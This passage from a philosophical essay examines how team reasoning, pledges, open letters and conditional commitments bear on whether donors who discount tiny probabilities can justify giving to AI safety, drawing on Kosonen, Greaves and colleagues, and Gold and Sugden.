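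The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose 30 grantmakers consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one and funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the project needed majority support, it would almost never get money. Real grantmakers read one another's evaluations, so their mistakes are not independent, but a rejected applicant can still keep asking until someone says yes.

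Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the scientists could agree to follow a majority vote. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to go with the median view on risky actions. A team reasoner's part in the best plan may therefore be to hold back from something she believes is right. Knowing that others reason as "we" isn't enough to make it safe for her to act on her own judgement, because they may disagree about what "we" should do.

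### Pledges, shared funds and open letters

Members of the community have several ways to show one another what they intend.

| Practice | What participants can all know | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Funding circle | The same applications and evaluations | Nothing in advance |
| Pooled fund | That managers will choose the grants | Only the money already paid in |
| Giving pledge | Who has promised to give | A promise, usually with any cause allowed |
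| Open letter | Who has signed a statement | Nothing, unless the statement includes a promise |

Members of a funding circle such as Lightcone Commons can learn directly what other funders think instead of guessing. Small donors who give through a pooled fund such as EA Funds don't have to agree on how to divide the money, because the fund's managers choose the grants. Neither arrangement shows participants why the others take part.

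Public pledges are better evidence that people will keep giving. The best known in effective altruism is Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, whose members reported having given about $25 million when Dietz was writing. According to 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can has assumed in past evaluations that its members would have given about 70% of the pledged money anyway. This makes the pledge less effective at raising money but no less useful as assurance, since Shivani wants to know what others will do, whether or not a pledge caused it. Her assurance is weaker because members can keep the pledge by buying bednets instead of reducing existential risk. The promise by Anthropic's co-founders leaves them equally free to choose other causes.

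Open letters are more specific about AI, and some of their supporters explicitly want them to create common knowledge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate.

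The letter probably does some of what Schulman hopes. A researcher who thought she was almost alone in her worries can see the names of more than a thousand others, and knows that they can see the list too. But the signatories have agreed only that coordination may be necessary, not on a plan. The letter calls on the government, while Schulman would also like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. An employee's signature also can't commit her company.

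Earlier letters show how little a signature guarantees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recalls that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it. The leading companies did not pause, and Musk is now chief executive of one of them, SpaceXAI. The newer statement that Mowshowitz discusses calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and scientific consensus that it can be safe. Its organizers also say they want to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. They report that 64% of the public agree with them. That figure is evidence that the opinion is common, but not that the people who hold it will act together.

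### Promises that depend on other people

A pledge to protest is the closest match to the treaty that Gold and Sugden use to explain Sugden's theory. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the organizers ask people to pledge to march in Washington, DC, for an international ban if enough others pledge too. They will schedule the march if they reach 100,000 pledges. They say that large marches can be powerful and small ones can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer doubts that small protests are worth the effort.

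As with the treaty, each person can commit first and wait for the others to commit before acting. The organizers can count pledges, so nobody has to guess how strangers think. But the pledge has no legal force, and some people who sign it may not march. If 60% of them turned up, a march planned for 100,000 would draw 60,000.

The pledge may also reveal more about people's reasoning than a donation does. The research institute MIRI, which promotes the march, tells supporters that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count". This is puzzling to someone who asks only what difference she makes, because once 100,000 people are coming, one more increases the crowd by 0.001%. It makes more sense if "count" means taking part in something that works, which is how a team reasoner would see it. But a person might also pledge because she enjoys a big crowd or wants to avoid wasting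 a trip on a march that fails.

A conditional pledge can succeed without complete agreement, as long as everyone accepts the same joint action. One commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter* pledged despite disagreeing with the book's thesis, and suspected that more people would sign if the organizers stressed the demand more than the belief behind it.

Donors could use the same design. Each might promise $10,000 to a testing project if 1,000 others do the same, and keep the money if too few join. In one version, the dominant assurance contract, the organizer pays a bonus to those who signed if the project misses its target. Drescher thinks it is an excellent idea and is puzzled that it hasn't caught on.

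Campaigners want AI companies to make conditional promises too. Organizers called a march in San Francisco in March 2026 to demand that the heads of the major companies publicly commit to stop developing frontier models if every other leading developer credibly does the same. They also wanted independent auditors to verify compliance, which would make the commitment more like a treaty than the protest pledge is. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi, who helps organize such protests, stresses the difference between a chief executive saying what he "expects" to happen and committing to it.

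### When assurance looks like collusion

Company leaders came closer to assuring one another in September 2026, and were sued within a week. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies across the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. The exchange resembled Gold and Sugden's open meeting, though none of the four had yet accepted a definite plan.

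Six days later, four people with paid AI subscriptions sued on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement between rivals that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down. If the court accepts this argument, each company could still slow down for its own reasons, but the companies would not be allowed to assure one another that they will all do so.

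Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for an exemption or for regulation. That would leave the government as a lawful source of assurance, but President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

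The suit concerns companies that sell competing products, so donors who tell one another about their grants have less to fear from it. Researchers at those companies are in a more awkward position, because the plaintiffs cite the July statement, which high-ranking employees of several companies signed, as an early stage of the alleged coordination. A researcher thinking of signing another such letter now has to consider whether her attempt to create common knowledge could become evidence against her employer.

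## What the conditions let a donor conclude about a tiny probability

Shivani has some assurance that other donors will give, but rather less about how they reason. What she can conclude depends partly on how she treats small chances when she decides alone, because some donors don't need to reason as part of a group.

### Donors who need the group's chance

Someone who maximizes expected value can justify a gift to AI safety without thinking about a group. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about such people that resembles Bacharach's about team benefactors. If they all value outcomes in the same way and agree on the probabilities, the best combination of their actions is always a Nash equilibrium. Any given combination has the same expected value for all of them, so if one of them could do better by acting differently, the new combination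 would be better than the best, which is impossible. They can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, so an expected-value maximizer may want team reasoning when her contribution works only alongside other people's, but not when every gift helps on its own.

Donors who dislike risk are in a different position. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give and thinks that preventing human extinction would be extraordinarily valuable. Her gift has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing it. Many people in her position prefer to fund global health because, they say, they are averse to risk. This explanation works only if they are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. Someone averse to risk in how the world turns out might well want to spend more on preventing catastrophes.

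When people each avoid risk in the difference they personally make, their group can be certain to do worse. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Greaves and colleagues don't specify the size of the harm, so the table uses half a life.

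| Total lives saved | Rio: safe | Rio: risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo: safe** | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| **Renzo: risky** | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Suppose each donor values the lives he saves at the square root of their number, which is one way to model risk aversion. The safe project is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, and the risky one is worth half of √4, which is 1. Both therefore choose the safe project and together save 3 lives, although two risky projects would have been certain to save 4. Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat, which occurs when people agree on the probabilities, yet for every equilibrium there is another combination of choices that never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. They conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but do not call them wrong.

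Rio and Renzo would avoid the problem if they disliked risk in the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues reply that one might then ask why the group should be these two and not everybody. Group identification explains Rio's choice of group, which is whoever he thinks of as "we", but doesn't justify it.

Thinking as a group doesn't always change a risk-averse donor's decision, either. The table compares Shivani with 100,000 donors like her, who together could buy enough bednets to save 250,000 lives. It uses Kosonen's cautious estimate that preventing a catastrophe would save 12 trillion lives, and the value of saving lives is again the square root of the number saved.

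| Value to a risk-averse donor or group | Bednets | AI safety, starting risk 0.1% | AI safety, starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shivani alone | 1.6 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 donors together | 500 | 35 | 1,732 |

On her own, Shivani prefers bednets by a wide margin in both cases. The group prefers bednets at the lower starting risk and AI safety at the higher one. At the lower risk, even a billion dollars has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of achieving nothing, and a group can dislike those odds as much as a person can.

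Some donors object more to unknown odds than to long ones. Trials can show how well bednets work, while estimates of what AI safety spending achieves rely far more on guesswork. Greaves and colleagues show that when people dislike unknown odds about the difference they each make, the result can also be collective defeat. In their example, two people bet on opposite colours of ball, and a win saves slightly more lives if they draw from an urn whose mixture nobody knows. If both use that urn, exactly one of them will win, so the uncertainty cancels out. Donors to AI safety all share the same doubt about what their money can do, so their uncertainty would not cancel out.

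### Thirty thousand asteroid defences

Donors who ignore tiny probabilities most clearly need a group. In Kosonen's asteroid case, many defence systems could together stop an asteroid that each would almost certainly miss. Kosonen gives no numbers, so suppose there are 30,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a hit. If n operators try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

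| Operators who try | Chance of stopping the asteroid | Chance that one particular operator's shot decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 101 | 1% | 1 in 10,100 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 13,500 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 200,000 |

As more operators take part, success becomes more likely, but each operator is less likely to make the difference, because somebody else will probably hit the asteroid anyway. Assurance that the others will take part therefore weakens an operator's individual reason to try but strengthens the group's reason.

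An operator who ignores any probability below 1% would never try if she considered only her own chance. If she considers the group's chance instead, she needs about 101 operators to take part, since 100 would leave the chance just under 1%. With 30,000 operators, ω, the probability that any given operator identifies with the group, has to be only about 1 in 300.

Bacharach's reasoner would not need even that. Even a lone shot improves the odds, so if the downside is small enough, a team that maximizes its expected result should try at any positive ω. The minimum of 101 arises only because the operator applies her threshold to the team's chance as well as to her own.

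Philosophers who defend discounting already combine chances within one person's life. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* for treating very small probabilities as zero. He holds that a person should assess similar choices over time together, and that if their total chance is above the threshold for discounting, she shouldn't discount any of them. Nicholas Smith takes a similar view. Kosonen notes that this assumes a rational person can commit herself to her own later choices. Thirty thousand operators can't commit one another in this way, so each needs another reason to rely on the rest, which assurance could provide.

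### Thresholds at which the group matters

Suppose 100,000 donors could each give $10,000 to AI safety, and the effects of their gifts add up. At the lower starting risk, Shivani's own chance is 1 in 10 billion and the group's is 1 in 100,000. Reasoning from the group's chance can change her decision only if the threshold below which she ignores a probability lies between those two figures. If it is higher, she ignores even the group's chance, and if it is lower, her own chance already counts.

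The number of others she needs depends on where her threshold falls within the range. If she ignores any probability below 1 in a million, at least 10,000 of the 100,000 must take part.

Published thresholds for ignoring a small probability vary so much that they give opposite answers. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in a 1777 essay (translated into English by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). According to Kosonen, he chose it because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by comparing a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours with a 37-year-old's. He thought the difference would worry nobody. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.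 He regards the choice as subjective within reason.

| Threshold | Donors needed, starting risk 0.1% | Donors needed, starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | about 69,000 | about 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 | 1 |

At the lower starting risk, a donor who accepts Buffon's threshold should ignore the group's chance even if all 100,000 donors identify with the group and have full assurance of one another. A donor who accepts Monton's threshold doesn't need the others, because her own chance is already about 200,000 times that threshold. At that risk, the two conditions matter only for a donor who accepts Condorcet's threshold, and reaching it takes more than two thirds of the donors. At the higher starting risk, the conditions also matter for a donor who accepts Buffon's.

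### Whose gifts count

The team can be small even when there are many donors. Suppose all 100,000 donors give to AI safety, but only 1,000 identify with the group and the other 99,000 would give regardless of what the team did. A team reasoner takes the outsiders' behaviour as given. Their 99,000 gifts reduce the risk equally under every plan she compares, so they give her no reason to prefer one plan over another. The team can add only 1,000 gifts, which lower the risk by 1 in 10 million. The relevant chance therefore comes from the expected contribution of T, the members who identify, and not from everything that S will give.

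Shivani doesn't need to know exactly how many people are in T. Because the effects add up, a 50% chance that 20,000 donors identify and a 50% chance that nobody else does is about as good as knowing that 10,000 do. This holds for Bacharach's version of the theory. Under Sugden's, she would first have to redraw the group to include only donors who have assurance of one another.

If nobody else identifies, T contains only Shivani and its chance is 1 in 10 billion again. If she doesn't identify either, team reasoning gives her no reason to donate, though Kosonen mentions other ways to justify counting the group's chance. One comes from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who argues that a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. The outcome must still be in doubt, partly because too few people might act. On this view, the 99,000 outsiders' gifts matter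 as much as anyone's, because Nefsky's conditions don't depend on how people reason. Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply the idea to the asteroid, where each shot has its own small chance of succeeding whatever the others do.

Evidential decision theory offers another justification. It recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen, even if the act doesn't cause it. If Shivani's giving is strong evidence that other donors will give, she can count their gifts. But if they are not much like her, or have already decided for reasons of their own, her choice may be weak evidence of theirs, and the theory then gives her little reason to count their gifts.

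### The gift's own effect stays the same

A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023), objects that the group's chance has no place in an individual's decision. Shivani can give or not give, the commenter argues, and these options differ by 1 in 10 billion however she thinks about them. The group's chance belongs to options she doesn't have, because she can't decide what other people do. The commenter accepts that discounting may be a mistake, but doesn't think collective probabilities make it one.

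The arithmetic is right, and team reasoning doesn't change it. But a team reasoner chooses among plans for the team, and ω already allows for donors who won't follow them. The objection therefore stands unless Shivani identifies with the group, in which case the commenter has described the wrong set of options.

A similar problem can arise inside the team. The team might compare a plan in which all 100,000 donors give to AI safety with one in which Shivani buys bednets and the other 99,999 give to AI safety. The first plan has a 1 in 10 billion higher chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the second saves 2.5 more lives through bednets. A team that ignores tiny differences in probability between two plans will prefer the second. By the same reasoning, it will then prefer to switch another donor to bednets, and so on until nobody gives to AI safety. But it also prefers the plan in which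 everyone gives to AI safety over the one in which nobody does, because a difference of 1 in 100,000 is large enough to count, so its preferences are circular.

The team can avoid this by using what Kosonen calls Baseline State Discounting, which compares each option with doing nothing. Both plans have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so if the threshold is 1 in a million, the team counts both chances in full. With 12 trillion future lives at stake, the first plan saves 120,000,000 lives in expectation and the second saves 119,998,802.5, so Shivani should give to AI safety. Neither Kosonen nor Gold and Sugden apply the method to team plans. If the comparison is sound, identification and assurance are not enough to help a donor who discounts, because her team also has to discount in the right way.

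The baseline method also has faults. With exactly 10,000 donors and a threshold of 1 in a million, one withdrawal would reduce the plan's value from 12 million lives to almost nothing. Kosonen shows that the method can also rank an option above the alternative when it is never better and sometimes worse. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and two space programmes would extend humanity's future by different amounts.

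| Years humanity survives | 3% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |
| Programme 2 | 2 billion | 2 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

Programme 1 is at least as good in every column and better in one. But if the team groups possibilities by how good they are, it ignores the chance of 5 billion years, which is 2% under Programme 1 and 1% under Programme 2. That leaves Programme 1 with a 3% chance of 2 billion years and Programme 2 with a 4% chance, so the team chooses Programme 2. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise method of discounting leads either to circular preferences or to verdicts much like the fanatical ones that discounters want to avoid. For a donor persuaded by this, it is simpler to stop discounting than to join a team.

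### When the best plan gives Shivani other work

Even a team with a good chance of preventing a catastrophe may not need Shivani's money for AI safety. Suppose the field could make good use of only 60,000 of the 100,000 gifts. The best plan would then send the other 40,000 elsewhere, but if the donors are all alike, the plan doesn't determine which of them should give to AI safety. Each donor could give to it with a probability of 60%, which would almost certainly bring the number of gifts within 1,000 of the target. The donors could also give through a pooled fund. Team reasoning supports doing one's part, which may mean funding something whose own chance of success is much smaller.

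Kosonen's estimates for other risks show how much smaller it could be.

| Cause | Reduction in risk from $10,000 | Reduction from 100,000 such gifts |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 500 million |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 1 in 330 billion |

With a threshold of 1 in a million, a team that considered each cause separately would ignore pandemics and asteroids even if every member worked on them. A team that considered existential catastrophes together would count gifts to those causes, because the gifts would be part of a plan whose total chance of success is above the threshold. Kosonen doubts that there is a privileged way to group possibilities, and accepts that people may be unable to make a non-negligible difference to some existential risks even by acting together.

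### When every chance rests on one fact

Adding people to a group raises its chance of success only if their individual chances are at least partly independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, who all face Pascal's Mugging. Even if they all pay, the chance that anyone receives the thousand quadrillion happy days is still tiny, because every payment depends on the same fact, whether the mugger has magical powers. Collective Difference-Making therefore recommends that they all ignore him. This is a point in its favour, since a principle that made everybody pay would remove the main reason for discounting tiny probabilities.

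Gifts to AI safety could share a weakness of this kind. Suppose every donor funds research that can help only if a certain theory about AI systems is true, and the theory has a 1 in a million chance of being true. However many donors there are, their joint chance of success can't exceed 1 in a million. Kosonen calculates the figure for AI safety by starting from a judgement about what a billion dollars would achieve and dividing that among the gifts, which avoids the mistake of multiplying one donor's chance without limit. Someone who instead multiplies one gift's chance by the number of donors has to ask how much the donors' chances depend on the same assumption.

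### Distant strangers and unknown numbers

Kosonen also raises two difficulties for Collective Difference-Making. One is that it violates Separability, the principle that what happens far away, beyond anyone's influence here, shouldn't affect which of two local options is better. On this view, an operator should try to stop the asteroid if enough other agents face the same choice, even in another galaxy, but shouldn't if none do. This may not be decisive, because Jeffrey Russell has shown that, given one further assumption, Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If that assumption holds, every theory has to give up a plausible principle.

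Leaving out distant agents can also lead to a worse collective outcome. Kosonen imagines many planets, each with one asteroid approaching and one defence that will almost certainly miss. If everyone tries, at least one planet will probably survive. If the people on each planet ignore all the others, nobody tries and every planet is lost. Counting fewer people's choices creates more of these Each-We Dilemmas, while counting more leads to more violations of Separability and may mean that one hardly ever discounts tiny probabilities. Group identification settles whose choices a donor counts, but she may still face an Each-We Dilemma with people outside her group, including future generations.

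The other difficulty is that nobody knows how many agents face choices with tiny probabilities. Kosonen points out that an estimate of this number can support itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others face such choices. If she ignores that chance, she considers only a small group and is right to discount tiny probabilities. If she takes it into account, the group is large and she is right not to discount them.

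Team reasoning makes the counting easier, since Shivani needs to estimate only the size of her own group and the share who identify with it. A conditional pledge would make it easier still, because she could count the donors who had signed.
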